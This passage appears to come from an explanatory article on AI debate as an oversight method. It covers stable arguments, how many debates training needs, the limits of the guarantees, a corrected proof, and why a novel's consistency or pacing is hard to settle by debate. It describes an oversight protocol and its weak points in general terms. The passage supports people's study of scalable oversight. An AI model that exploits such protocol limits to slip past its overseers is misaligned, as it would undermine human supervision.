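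Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With *d* rounds, the number needed to get a useful signal grows roughly as *ρᵈ*, compared with *qᵈ* if the opponent picks one of *q* smaller claims at random. With ten smaller claims, five rounds and a *ρ* of 4, that is about 1,000 debates instead of 100,000.

The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which makes it less useful but not less safe. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. In July 2026 the researchers published a corrected proof after finding a mistake in their original definition of stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a simpler method for the same stable problems, with guarantees that hold in the worst case.

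Some global properties meet these conditions better than others. The claim that a 40-chapter novel never contradicts itself requires all 780 pairs of chapters to agree. One contradictory pair makes it false, so the argument is as unstable as possible, and the method takes no less work than checking every pair. The method may work better for large code changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover could offer many tests that together make it likely the code works, even though no single test is decisive.

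Whether the middle of a novel drags is also hard to settle by debate. The debate has to end with something the judge can assess alone, but whether chapter 18 is slow depends on what the reader has been waiting for since chapter 3. The claim looks stable at first because, if eight of the middle's ten chapters are slow, being wrong about one of them hardly matters.
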